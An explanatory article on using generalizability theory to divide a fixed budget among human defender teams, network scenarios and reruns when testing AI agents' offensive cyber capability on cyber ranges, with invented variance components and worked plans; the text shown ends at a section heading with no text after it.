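# Generalizability theory for live cyber trials: how to divide a budget among defender teams, network scenarios and AI agent reruns

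## What does a live cyber trial measure, and why is it hard to plan?

A live cyber trial tests an AI agent by having it attack a computer network while human defenders try to stop it. The agent is the whole system under test, made up of a language model, the software that lets it run commands and read the results, and settings such as how much text it may process in one attempt. The network is a cyber range, an isolated replica of the systems a company or ministry might run. People who commission these trials usually want to know how dangerous the agent would be against other defenders and networks. Generalizability theory is a statistical method, developed in educational testing, for drawing conclusions about a wider set of conditions from the ones tested. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the agent, the defenders, the network and chance, and predicts how precise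 a trial would be with different numbers of defender teams, networks and reruns.

### Matches and scores

A trial is made up of matches. In each match, one AI agent attacks one scenario once, while one team defends it. The defender team (or "blue team") is the group of people who monitor and protect the network during the match. A scenario consists of a network, its weaknesses, its normal activity and the attacker's goal, so the same machines with a new goal make a new scenario. A rerun repeats a match with the same agent, team and scenario, and differs from the original only by chance.

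The simplest score is whether the agent reached its goal. It is easy to explain but discards information, because an agent that fails at the last step gets the same zero as one that never got started. A finer score is the share of attack steps completed. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has a cyber range called The Last Ones, where an attack on a simulated corporate network takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps but never finished, so the goal score alone would have ranked it level with models that barely got into the network.

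Draws cause the same trouble when both sides score points. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes 23 matches in which two AI teams each guarded a machine and attacked the other's. Teams earned points by capturing "flags", hidden strings of text that prove a break-in, and lost points if their own services went down. Twelve matches were draws, most often with no flag captured and every service still running. Only three of the eleven decisive results came from a captured flag. However, the AI teams gained an initial foothold in 28% of their deployments, and if each foothold that earned no points had led to a flag, attack victories would have risen from three to nine. A planner who pays for every match therefore has good reason to record footholds as well as flags.

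Time to detection is how long the attacker works before the defenders notice, so it can be measured only when someone is watching. It matters because staying hidden takes an attacker effort. On The Last Ones, an agent could set off any number of alarms without penalty, as AISI acknowledged, so stealth did not improve its score. When a team never notices the attack, the length of the match gives only a lower limit on the time to detection.

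### Why the same agent gets different scores

A language model computes a probability for every fragment of text that might come next, and the surrounding software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. An agent given the same task twice may therefore start by scanning a different server each time. The results of each scan feed into the next choice, so after a few dozen choices the two attacks may have little in common. Testers can reduce the randomness of the draw, but small differences remain. Busy computers process requests in varying batches, which can change the rounding in the arithmetic. A service on the range may respond slowly, or a simulated employee may log in at an inconvenient moment. Live defenders add more chance variation, since someone may or may not have the right log open when the intruder passes through.

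The resulting spread can be large even with no defenders present. Mythos Preview's three successes and seven failures on The Last Ones came from one model on one network, so differences between teams or scenarios can't explain them. AISI published the spread without tracing its causes. Ten attempts also leave the underlying success rate very uncertain. By the usual 95% standard, three successes in ten are consistent with any true rate from about 7% to about 65%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model solved the range in 6 of 10 attempts. The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself, though the later version may well be better, and it was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower.

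This is a good reason for reruns, since a tester who ran each model once on The Last Ones could easily have ranked them wrongly.

### What a planner can buy, and at what price

Reruns average out chance, but the defenders may still have been unusually good, or the network may have happened to suit the agent. The planner has to recruit more teams to average out differences in defenders' skill, and obtain more scenarios to average out the peculiarities of a network. Most budgets can't cover large numbers of reruns, teams and scenarios.

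The parts of a live cyber trial differ widely in price, and agent compute is the cheap part. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) describes Zero Energy, a hardened AISI range with no human defenders. It gives a median cost of $168 for a successful run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and about $50 for a run of a little over five hours. The range itself took five months to design, build and secure.

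Not every scenario takes that long. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a page from the security company that helped AISI build its ranges, advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios and the ability to run several ranges at once. A planner can therefore rent an existing network and pay for custom work only where the research question requires it. But networks from one supplier may resemble one another more than the networks of different organisations do. If so, ten of them would capture less variation than ten organisations' own networks.

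Human defenders are harder to find. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) mainly tests automated defenders against an automated attacker, but for comparison, five people with experience in log analysis did the same defence task. Three faced one version of the attacker and two faced another. With groups that small, a difference in scores could be due to the attackers or to who happened to be in each group.

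*NATO’s Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn brought AI agents into the exercise in November 2026. *AI Enters NATO’s Cyber Drill* (Teige, 2026) reports more than 250 participants from over 40 countries and an active phase of five days. Because Crossed Swords exists to train people in offensive operations, its organisers are unlikely to have these specialists repeat the same match many times to gather statistical data.

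A rerun on an undefended range requires resetting the machines and paying for compute. In a live trial, it also takes up the defenders' time. If five people cover the 15.4 hours of the median Zero Energy run at an assumed $100 an hour each, their time costs $7,700, about 46 times the agent's $168. Capping the match at a working day might save about half of that, but people would still account for nearly all of the cost. The defenders also remember the previous match, so the second may not be a true repeat of the first.

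Running an agent ten or a hundred times makes sense when runs cost a few hundred dollars, but not in live trials. Once a scenario is ready and a team is on site, another match with the same team may cost only a little less than a match with a new one. The saving depends on the costs of recruitment, travel and briefing, which vary from trial to trial.

### Why undefended networks no longer suffice

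Until recently a planner could avoid most of this expense by leaving the defenders out, because undefended networks were hard enough to separate strong agents from weak ones. After testing Mythos Preview in April 2026, AISI warned that environments without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the most capable models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, a much harder network, in every completed run. The network's machines had automated protection, but *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) notes that there was no security team and no human or AI response to incidents. When every run succeeds, pass or fail can't show which agent is better. The time and money each agent needed can still help compare them, but neither shows what would have happened if a security team had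 been monitoring the network.

RAND, an American research organisation, had by then made the general case for including defenders in cyber tests. In an earlier RAND study, people had eight hours to work on a set of hacking challenges with the chatbots available in August 2025, and almost nobody solved the harder ones. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI coding agent, which solved each in under an hour with little guidance, for less than $20 in total. They concluded that tests of passive, vulnerable systems were close to their limit, and that useful assessments would probably need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They added that AI may also be strengthening defenders, which offence-only tests cannot measure.

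Sperisen and colleagues acknowledged that tests with active defenders are considerably more complex and expensive to build, and that their results depend on how skilled the defenders are. The dependence on skill is the more serious problem for a planner, because spending more on the same design does not remove it. The reason to hold a live trial is that real organisations have skilled defenders, whose reactions can decide whether an attack succeeds. But a score against one team then reflects that team's skill as well as the agent's.

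Using AI defenders can avoid the cost of human teams. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) runs each scenario first without a defending agent and then with one, on the same infrastructure, so the difference shows the effect of the defence. An AI defender doesn't tire, and the tester can restore it to its starting state before every match, which makes reruns cheap again. This may be the right test for an organisation that plans to defend itself with the same software. Anyone who wants to know how an agent fares against human security staff would need evidence that the AI defender behaves like them, and collecting it requires matches with human staff.

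### A hundred reruns, two teams, one network

An invented example shows what can go wrong. A planner has two defender teams, one network and enough money for a hundred matches, and gives fifty to each team. The score is the share of attack steps completed. Against the stronger team the agent completes 30% of the steps on average, and against the weaker team 70%. Individual matches typically land about 20 points above or below the average for their team. (For simplicity, assume that nobody learns anything between matches.)

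Fifty matches per team average out most of that chance variation. The overall mean is 50%, with a typical error from chance of about 2 points. With a single match per team, the error would have been about 14 points. Another hundred matches would reduce it from 2 points to about 1.4.

That is a precise estimate of how far this agent gets against these two teams on this network. But a ministry would want to know how the agent would do against the teams that guard its hospitals or power stations, and a third team might hold the agent to 10% or let it reach 90%. The 40-point gap between the two teams suggests that the average of any two teams will typically differ from the average of all such teams by roughly 20 points, ten times the error from chance. More matches with the same two teams would not reduce the 20-point error. That figure is also uncertain because it is based on the gap between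 only two teams.

Using a single network is a worse problem, because the results can't show how much scores vary between networks. The two teams' results at least differed, which warned the planner that the choice of team mattered. If the one network happened to contain a weakness that the agent handles unusually well, all hundred matches would share that advantage and nothing in the scores would reveal it. A report that put the agent at "50%, plus or minus 4 points" would be arithmetically correct but would mislead almost everyone who read it, because the margin leaves out variation between networks.

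Some of the hundred matches should clearly have gone to other teams or other networks, but it is much harder to say how many should have gone to each. With a fixed budget and a stated claim, a planner has to decide whether to spend the next unit of money on another defender team, another scenario or another rerun. That decision depends on what each one costs and how much each one moves the score. Before the trial, the planner can usually get quotes only for the costs.

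## How does generalizability theory split a match score into its sources?

Generalizability theory treats a match score as the sum of several effects. The agent, the defender team and the scenario each have an effect, as do particular combinations of them, and the rest is chance. A statistician can't separate these effects using a single score, but can estimate how much each kind varies with enough matches across enough agents, teams and scenarios.

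### From one error term to several

In classical test theory, the older approach to exams and psychological tests, an observed score X is a true score T plus an error E. The error covers everything else that could have changed the score, such as an unusually hard set of questions or a strict marker. A tester can estimate the overall size of E, but this estimate doesn't show whether the exam needs more questions or more markers. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, considered this single error term too crude for measurements with many sources of error.

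Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser proposed an alternative in *Theory of Generalizability* (1963). They asked how well a tester can generalize from one observation to a "universe" of all the observations that would have served the tester's purpose. Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam (1965) extended the idea to measurements whose conditions vary in several ways at once, in *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance*. In their example, two psychiatrists rated 12 patients on six symptoms of anxiety. The psychiatrists were about equally severe on average, but patients' standing changed a good deal from one symptom to another. Someone who wanted better scores therefore had more reason to add symptoms than to add psychiatrists, and a single error term would have hidden this.

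Most researchers date the theory to the 1972 book *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* by Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam, though Brennan and Liao (2020) note in *Generalizability Theory References* that most of the research behind it was done in the 1960s. Robert Brennan's 2001 textbook covers the theory at length.

### The parts of a match score

An analyst first decides what the scores should describe, which generalizability theory calls the object of measurement. In a live cyber trial, this is the agent. The conditions that could have been different, such as the teams, scenarios and reruns, are called facets. The choice of object determines what counts as error. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, give the example of a language model that works unusually well with one piece of the software around it. A buyer choosing a complete system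 wants the score to reflect that advantage, but for someone ranking the underlying models it is error. The agent in a live cyber trial includes its software, so its score should include the advantage.

Suppose that every agent attacks every scenario against every team, and does so several times. The score of agent a against team d on scenario s in rerun r is then

X = μ + ν(a) + ν(d) + ν(s) + ν(ad) + ν(as) + ν(ds) + ν(ads) + ν(r)

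where μ is the average over all agents and conditions, and each ν is the number of points that one effect adds or takes away. The effects with a single letter a, d or s are main effects. Those with two or three letters are interactions, and they hold whatever the main effects can't explain about a combination. An agent's universe score is μ + ν(a), the average it would get over all the teams and scenarios the planner would accept, with endless reruns.

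Suppose a match ends with a score of 56 out of 100. That score could combine an overall average of 50, an agent 12 points above average, a strong team that lowers attackers' scores by 8 points, and an easy scenario that adds 10, for a subtotal of 64. The agent does 5 points worse than usual against this team and 9 better than usual on this scenario, while the team defends this scenario 6 points less well than its general strength would suggest, which brings the total to 74. The specific combination of agent, team and scenario subtracts 4 more points, and bad luck subtracts 14.

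Reruns have only one term because each rerun belongs to a single combination of agent, team and scenario. The third run against one team shares only its number with the third run against another, so there is no general "third-run effect" to estimate. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the same structure for ordinary AI tests, where the tester first draws a task and the agent then produces a run that depends on that task.

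### Eight variance components

Each effect has a variance, which is the average of its squared size across many matches. These variances are called variance components, and a generalizability study (G study) is a trial that estimates them. The table gives invented values for a score of attack progress from 0 to 100. Variances are in squared points, so the table also gives their square roots, which are the typical sizes of the effects in points.

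| Component | Squared points | Typical size in points | A large value would mean that |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ²(a), agent | 150 | 12.2 | some agents are better attackers overall |
| σ²(d), team | 60 | 7.7 | some teams hold all agents to lower scores |
| σ²(s), scenario | 120 | 11.0 | some scenarios are easier for all agents |
| σ²(ad), agent and team | 30 | 5.5 | some agents do better against some teams |
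| σ²(as), agent and scenario | 90 | 9.5 | some agents do better on some scenarios |
| σ²(ds), team and scenario | 40 | 6.3 | some teams defend some scenarios better |
| σ²(ads), all three together | 20 | 4.5 | particular match-ups have results of their own |
| σ²(r), rerun | 200 | 14.1 | the same match comes out differently by chance |

The components add up to 710, the variance of a single match score. Real differences between agents make up 150 of that, or 21%.

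The agent-by-team component σ²(ad) would be large if some agents were noisy and some teams watched their alerts closely. A fast, noisy agent might do well against a team that is slow to investigate and badly against one that investigates quickly, while a patient agent might get similar results against both. Suppose agent A leads agent B by 10 points on average, but by 18 against one team and 2 against another. A's lead depends heavily on which team the planner recruits.

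Agents' relative standing can also depend on the scenario. One agent may be good at stealing passwords on an office network but poor at attacking industrial controllers, while another may be the reverse. The variance component for this effect, σ²(as), is three times σ²(ad) in the invented figures, so agents' standing changes more between networks than between teams.

The team and scenario component σ²(ds) covers how well each team suits each scenario, whichever agent is attacking. For example, a team that knows cloud systems well will tend to stop more attacks on a cloud network. The three-way component σ²(ads) covers effects specific to one combination of agent, team and scenario. An agent might favour a technique that works only on one network, and only against a team that leaves a certain log unread. The chance component σ²(r), the largest in this example, covers everything that changes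 when the same agent, team and scenario are matched again.

### What the model assumes

The basic version of the theory assumes that the teams, scenarios and agents in a trial are random samples from very large sets. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, concedes that this is rarely if ever literally true but calls it a useful idealization. It may be less useful for cyber trials than for exams. Teams that volunteer are probably keener than average, so a planner who generalizes from them to all teams will tend to underrate the agents.

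The effects must also be uncorrelated, which mostly follows from random sampling but would fail if the organisers gave the hardest networks to the strongest teams. The effects don't have to be normally distributed. Gleser and colleagues also assumed that the order of the observations makes no difference, which is false whenever human defenders learn from an earlier match.

Adding effects together also becomes unrealistic near the ends of the scale. An agent that already completes 95% of an attack can't gain another 20 points from an easy network. Hardy and colleagues, whose tasks are either passed or failed, avoid this by adding effects on the log-odds of success, which have no upper or lower limit. For attack progress, adding effects on the raw score is reasonable as long as most scores stay well away from 0 and 100.

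### Why a comparison has less error than a score

Suppose each agent meets the same n_d teams on the same n_s scenarios, n_r times in each combination, and its result is the average score over all those matches. The average of n uncorrelated effects has 1/n the variance of a single effect, so each variance component is divided by the number of separate effects of that kind in the average.

Team effects come from n_d different teams, so they contribute 60/n_d however many matches each team plays. The agent and scenario component contributes 90/n_s. There are n_d × n_s combinations of team and scenario, so σ²(ds) and σ²(ads) become 40/(n_d n_s) and 20/(n_d n_s). Only chance is new in every match, so it contributes 200/(n_d n_s n_r). In general, the divisor is the product of the sample sizes for every letter in the component except a. For reruns, the divisor includes all three sample sizes because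 each rerun belongs to one team and one scenario.

Absolute error is the difference between an agent's average and its universe score. Every component except σ²(a) contributes to it:

σ²(Δ) = (60 + 30)/n_d + (120 + 90)/n_s + (40 + 20)/(n_d n_s) + 200/(n_d n_s n_r)

σ²(Δ) = 90/n_d + 210/n_s + 60/(n_d n_s) + 200/(n_d n_s n_r)

Relative error matters when the planner wants to rank agents. Subtract agent B's average from agent A's. Both averages contain μ and the effects of the same teams, the same scenarios and the same pairings of team with scenario, so all of these cancel. If one network is so easy that it adds 11 points to everybody's score, A's lead over B stays exactly as it was. What remains, apart from the real difference between the agents, is the interactions that involve an agent, and chance:

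σ²(δ) = 30/n_d + 90/n_s + 20/(n_d n_s) + 200/(n_d n_s n_r)

Strictly, this is the error in one agent's distance from the average of all agents under the same conditions. The difference between two agents' scores contains two such errors, so its error variance is 2σ²(δ).

If each agent plays all hundred matches in the earlier plan, with two teams and one network, these formulas give a relative error variance of 15 + 90 + 10 + 2 = 117. The absolute error variance is 45 + 210 + 30 + 2 = 287, and its square root is about 17 points. The single network contributes 210 of the 287, while chance, the largest component in a single match, contributes 2.

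The comparison is better but still poor. The error in the gap between two agents is typically about 15 points (the square root of 2 × 117), while the real gap between two randomly drawn agents is typically about 17 points. Even after a hundred matches per agent, the planner would often rank the worse agent first.

### Two coefficients

The generalizability coefficient compares the variance between agents with relative error:

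Eρ² = σ²(a) / (σ²(a) + σ²(δ))

The symbol stands for an expected squared correlation, because the coefficient approximates the squared correlation between the agents' averages and their universe scores. The coefficient ranges from 0, when the ranking is all error, to 1, when there is no error. In the hundred-match plan it is 150/267, or 0.56.

The dependability coefficient uses absolute error instead:

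Φ = σ²(a) / (σ²(a) + σ²(Δ))

Here it is 150/437, or 0.34. It can't be higher than Eρ², since absolute error includes everything in relative error.

Both coefficients depend on how different the agents are. If the agents performed similarly and σ²(a) were only 30, Eρ² would fall from 0.56 to 0.20, although the error variance would still be 117. A low coefficient may therefore mean that the trial was imprecise or that the agents were nearly equal. Brennan advises reporting error variances alongside the coefficients. A ministry that wants to know how dangerous one agent is should look mainly at the absolute error in points. A trial with only one agent cannot estimate the variance between agents.

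### Crossed and nested designs

Two facets are crossed when every level of one is paired with every level of the other, as when two teams each defend both a hospital network and a bank network. Teams are nested in scenarios if the hospital's staff defend only the hospital network and the bank's staff defend only the bank network. The nested design is closer to real life, and it may be the only practical one if staff can't leave their employer or learn an unfamiliar network in time.

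Nesting teams within scenarios merges some variance components. If the hospital's staff do badly, they may be a weak team in general or a good team that struggles with this network, and no match in the trial can show which. The analysis therefore gives one component for teams within scenarios, worth 60 + 40 = 100 in the example. The two interactions between agents and teams also merge, into 30 + 20 = 50.

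A nested design can still be more precise than a crossed one. In *Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (1992) gives the example of a hypothetical writing test with three essay topics. The generalizability coefficient, Eρ², is 0.74 if the same two markers read all the essays. It rises to 0.76 if each topic has its own two markers, because differences between individual markers average out better over six markers than over two. But six markers cost more to recruit. For the G study, Brennan prefers a fully crossed design because it estimates the variance components separately, and a planner can use them to predict the precision of nested designs. A nested G study merges some of the components, and they can't be separated afterward.

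Nesting teams within agents is much more harmful. If agents A and B face different teams, a strong team makes its opponent look weak, and the team effects no longer cancel when the planner subtracts one agent's average from the other's. In the hundred-match plan, giving each agent its own two teams would raise the relative error variance from 117 to 167. The small human comparison in the earlier study of automated defenders had this structure.

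### Random and fixed facets

A facet is random when its levels represent a wider set. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) treats both benchmarks and scaffolds (the software around a model) as random because it tests whether a model's position would hold if either changed. A health ministry that tests agents on one hospital's network to learn about hospitals in general should treat scenarios as random too.

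A facet is fixed when the claim concerns only the levels in the trial. For example, the owner of a power station may only want to know which agent most threatens that station's network. If an agent is especially good at attacking that network, the owner wants the score to show it. The agent and scenario component then counts as real variance between agents instead of error, so that variance becomes σ²(a) + σ²(as)/n_s. Scenario difficulty also drops out of absolute error, because it is part of what the owner wants to measure.

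The same hundred matches per agent can support all three of the following claims, with very different precision.

| The claim covers | Variance between agents | σ²(δ) | Eρ² | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| other teams and other scenarios | 150 | 117 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| other teams, this scenario only | 240 | 27 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| these two teams, this scenario only | 265 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In each row the variance between agents and the relative error add up to 267. Fixing a facet leaves the data unchanged but moves variance from error to signal, because the planner gives up any claim about other teams or networks. The bottom row is the claim behind the earlier "50%, plus or minus 4 points". At least one facet has to remain random, or all error would be zero by definition. In a cyber trial that facet is always reruns, because nobody wants a result that holds only for the exact runs that took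 place.

### What a trial can't separate

A planner who runs only one scenario would also get the middle row of the table, by accident. The analysis couldn't separate an agent's general skill from its particular skill on that network, so it would put the variance between agents at about 240 instead of 150. The planner would then calculate an Eρ² of 0.90 and might well report it for networks in general, where the correct figure is 0.56. Any facet with a single level causes this problem, and *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of teaching slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), calls it "the problem of one".

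Without reruns, the planner can't separate the three-way interaction from luck. Suppose each agent meets each team on each scenario exactly once. In the match that ended at 56, the three-way interaction lowered the score by 4 points and bad luck lowered it by 14. The planner can use the other matches to estimate the main effects and the two-way interactions, but is left with a single shortfall of 18 points. It could be all luck, or it could be a real weakness of this agent against this team on this network that would return in every rerun. The same is true of every other match, so the analysis gives one merged variance component of about 220 instead of 20 for the interaction and 200 for luck.

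Running each combination twice lets the planner separate the three-way interaction, σ²(ads), from the rerun noise, σ²(r). The agent, team and scenario are the same in both runs, so only chance can make the two scores differ, and half the average squared difference between them estimates σ²(r). Subtracting that estimate from the merged component leaves σ²(ads). Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, argues for recording repeated trials for the same reason. With one graded answer per model and question, nobody can distinguish a model's particular strength on that question from a lucky guess. Repeats are rare in the public leaderboard data that Hardy and colleagues analysed, so they left the three-way interaction merged with the noise.

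The merged figure is enough to predict the error of other trials with one run per combination, where the two parts always appear together as 220/(n_d n_s). It is not enough to predict the effect of reruns, which reduce only the chance part. Four runs of each combination would cut the 220 to 55 if it were all chance, but would leave it at 220 if it were all interaction, and the money for the extra three runs would be wasted. In the invented example, four runs would cut it to 20 + 200/4 = 70, but a planner who had run every combination only once could not have known that.

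## How does a decision study compare ways to spend the same budget?

A decision study (D study) predicts the precision of a planned trial. The planner chooses the numbers of teams, scenarios and reruns, then puts them into the formulas for relative and absolute error along with the variance components from a G study. As Brennan notes, these numbers can differ from those in the G study, so a G study with three teams can predict the error of a trial with six.

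The comparisons below use the invented components from the previous section and treat them as exact, although a G study with only a few teams would give only rough estimates of them. A plan written as 6 × 4 × 1 has six teams, four scenarios and one run of each combination.

### Twenty-four matches per agent

Suppose each agent can play 24 matches, and matches are the only thing that costs money. Here are four ways to use them.

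| Teams × scenarios × runs | σ²(δ) | Eρ² | σ²(Δ) | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 × 6 | 73.3 | 0.67 | 173.3 | 0.46 |
| 6 × 4 × 1 | 36.7 | 0.80 | 78.3 | 0.66 |
| 4 × 6 × 1 | 31.7 | 0.83 | 68.3 | 0.69 |
| 3 × 8 × 1 | 30.4 | 0.83 | 67.1 | 0.69 |

Every plan has 24 matches, so chance adds 200/24, or 8.3, to the absolute error variance in every row. The rest depends on how many teams and scenarios the matches are spread across. With two of each, teams add 45 and scenarios add 105. With four teams and six scenarios, they add 22.5 and 35. Six teams and four scenarios give a slightly larger error, because scenarios vary more than teams in this example.

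The coefficients understate the differences between plans, which is another reason to compare error variances. Relative error variance falls by more than half from the top row to the bottom one, but Eρ² rises only from 0.67 to 0.83. A coefficient gets harder to raise as it approaches 1. By Brennan's calculation, a test needs 22% more questions to raise its coefficient from 0.50 to 0.55, and 111% more to raise it from 0.90 to 0.95.

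### Why repeated matches lose when only matches cost money

The three better plans never repeat a match. In fact the best plan never will at these prices, and the proof is short. Both error variances have the same form:

error variance = A/n_d + B/n_s + C/(n_d n_s) + R/(n_d n_s n_r)

For absolute error, A is 90, B is 210, C is 60 and R is 200. For relative error, A is 30, B is 90, C is 20 and R is still 200.

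A plan that runs each combination n_r times, where n_r is more than one, can't be the best use of a fixed number of matches. Another plan could keep the same number of scenarios, use n_r times as many teams, and run each combination once. The R term would stay the same because the number of matches would, and the B term would stay the same because the number of scenarios would. But the A and C terms would shrink to 1/n_r of their former size, so the new plan would have less error.

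For example, replacing reruns with teams turns 2 teams × 2 scenarios × 6 reruns into 12 × 2 × 1 and cuts the absolute error variance from 173 to 123. That is still a poor plan, because spreading the same 24 matches over more scenarios instead, as 2 × 12 × 1, would cut the variance to 73.

The proof assumes that new teams add no expense beyond their matches, which is unrealistic. It also assumes that the planner wants to generalize to other teams and scenarios, since reruns are better for some narrower claims. The proof covers only the precision of an agent's average. A G study still needs some repeated matches to separate luck from the three-way interaction.

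### What endless reruns can achieve

Reruns reduce only the R term. With two teams and two scenarios, running each combination once gives an Eρ² of 0.57 and a Φ of 0.41. Running each six times raises them to 0.67 and 0.46. With unlimited reruns, the R term would vanish, leaving a relative error variance of 15 + 45 + 5 = 65 and an absolute error variance of 45 + 105 + 15 = 165. Eρ² would then be 150/215, or 0.70, and Φ would be 150/315, or 0.48. These are the highest possible values for a trial with two teams and two scenarios, and an agent's score would still typically be off by about 13 points.

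Adding a third scenario can reduce absolute error more than endless reruns on two scenarios. Two teams on three scenarios, with one run of each combination, need only six matches per agent and give an absolute error variance of 45 + 70 + 10 + 33 = 158, compared with 165 for endless reruns on two scenarios. For ranking agents, six matches are too few to exceed the ceiling, but twelve matches, with three teams on four scenarios, do so with an Eρ² of 0.75.

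So a trial with more matches can be less precise than one with fewer. Sanders, Theunissen and Baas (1988), in *Minimizing the number of observations*, point out that this can't happen in classical test theory, which has a single error term. In their example, each person's score depends on two facets, such as questions and raters. Six conditions of each facet give 36 observations per person and a coefficient of 0.833. Eleven conditions of the more variable facet and three of the other give 33 observations and a coefficient of 0.838.

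Ordinary AI benchmarks have the same limit. Stanford AIMS Lab found, in a simulated test where raters grade models' answers, that adding questions can only partly make up for having too few raters.

### How many teams for each scenario?

With one run per combination, the number of teams times the number of scenarios equals the number of matches per agent, N. The C and R terms then sum to (C + R)/N however the planner divides the matches, so the planner only has to minimize A/n_d + B/n_s. Sanders and Eggen (1991) likewise note in *The Optimum Allocation Of Measurements In Balanced Random Effects Models* that dropping the error term from the problem leaves the best plan unchanged.

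Multiplying those two terms gives AB/(n_d n_s), which is AB/N and therefore also fixed. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. The best plan therefore makes A/n_d equal to B/n_s, which means that

n_d / n_s = A / B

and, since n_d × n_s = N,

n_d = √(N × A/B) and n_s = √(N × B/A)

The matches are best divided when teams and scenarios contribute equal amounts of error. For absolute error, A/B is 90/210, so the best ratio is three teams to seven scenarios. With 24 matches, the formulas give 3.2 teams and 7.5 scenarios for absolute error, and 2.8 teams and 8.5 scenarios for relative error. The best whole-number plan is 3 × 8 × 1 in both cases.

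*Maximizing the coefficient of generalizability in multi-facet decision studies* (Woodward and Joe, 1973) derives this solution, and *Alternative Solutions For Optimization Problems In Generalizability Theory* (Sanders, 1991) restates it. The formula for each sample size contains a square root, but the ratio between the sample sizes doesn't, so if scenarios contribute four times as much variance as teams, the planner needs four times as many scenarios as teams rather than twice as many.

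Even with the best split, the number of matches needed rises quickly as the target precision increases. To halve both the team term and the scenario term, a planner has to double both the teams and the scenarios, which takes four times as many matches. Sanders, Theunissen and Baas tabulate the observations needed per person in Woodward and Joe's example. Before rounding, a coefficient of 0.80 takes 22.5 observations, 0.90 takes 77 and 0.95 takes 267.

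### Adding prices

In practice teams and scenarios cost money before the first match starts. Suppose the planner has 200 units of money to test two agents. Each scenario costs 20 units to obtain, each team costs 5 to recruit and brief, and each match costs 1. Both agents play every combination, so

cost = 20n_s + 5n_d + 2n_d n_s n_r

These prices are invented too, but the form of the cost function is established. Sanders, Theunissen and Baas (1989), in *Maximizing the coefficient of generalizability under the constraint of limited resources*, allow a price for each condition of either facet and another for each combination of conditions from the two facets. In an essay exam, these would be the prices of writing a question, hiring a rater, and having one rater mark everybody's answers to one question.

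The table compares seven plans that cost between 188 and 200 units. The last column is the standard error of an agent's score in points, calculated as the square root of σ²(Δ).

| Teams × scenarios × runs | Matches per agent | Cost | σ²(Δ) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 × 18 | 72 | 194 | 167.8 | 13.0 |
| 12 × 3 × 1 | 36 | 192 | 84.7 | 9.2 |
| 9 × 4 × 1 | 36 | 197 | 69.7 | 8.3 |
| 6 × 5 × 1 | 30 | 190 | 65.7 | 8.1 |
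| 4 × 6 × 1 | 24 | 188 | 68.3 | 8.3 |
| 3 × 7 × 1 | 21 | 197 | 72.4 | 8.5 |
| 4 × 5 × 2 | 40 | 200 | 72.5 | 8.5 |

The plan with the most matches, 2 × 2 × 18, is by far the worst. Its two teams and two scenarios use only 50 units of the budget, and the other 144 go to matches that hardly improve the result. The plan with six teams and five scenarios, 6 × 5 × 1, has fewer than half as many matches and the smallest error of any plan within the budget. If an agent scored 50 under each plan, the 95% margin would be about 16 points either way with 6 × 5 × 1 and about 25 points with 2 × 2 × 18.

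The comparison between the two agents is also more precise with 6 × 5 × 1. The error in the gap between their scores is typically 7.8 points, compared with 11.6 points for 2 × 2 × 18. The real gap is typically about 17 points.

Whether an error of 8.1 points is acceptable depends on how the planner will use the score. Kane's error-tolerance ratio, described by Brennan, divides the typical error by the error the user can tolerate. For a ministry that can accept an error of 10 points, the ratio is 0.81 under the best plan and 1.3 under the worst. If the ministry can accept only 5 points, even the best plan has too much error, and the ministry needs a larger budget or a narrower claim. Doubling the budget to 400 units would pay for eight teams on ten scenarios and reduce the standard error to 6.0 points.

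### How prices change the split

When only matches cost money, the best plan has more than twice as many scenarios as teams. Once a scenario costs four times as much as a team, the best plan has slightly more teams than scenarios.

The extreme case is one where matches are free and only teams and scenarios cost money. Ignoring the small C term, the planner then minimizes A/n_d + B/n_s with a budget of 5n_d + 20n_s, and the best ratio is

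n_d / n_s = √( (A/5) / (B/20) )

or about 1.3 teams per scenario. This time the ratio does contain a square root, because the budget limits a sum instead of a product. The example has both kinds of cost. If fractions of a team were possible, its best plan would have about 5.6 teams and 5.5 scenarios, a ratio of 1.0. That lies between the 0.43 for a trial where only matches cost money and the 1.3 for a trial where matches are free.

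Sanders shows how much the best plan depends on the largest expense. In one version of the exam problem, each question costs $40, raters cost nothing to hire, and having one rater mark one question for every examinee costs $80. With a budget of $3,000, the best plan before rounding is 8.8 questions and 3.8 raters. Adding an $80 charge for each rater changes it only slightly, to 9.1 questions and 3.3 raters, because marking still takes most of the money. If marking is free but the question and rater charges remain, the best plan is 40.9 questions and 17 raters.

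A planner should therefore get good quotes for the largest cost first, because a wrong guess there would do the most damage. In the 6 × 5 × 1 plan, the largest cost is scenarios, which account for 100 of the 190 units, compared with 60 for matches and 30 for teams.

### Why the best plan has close rivals

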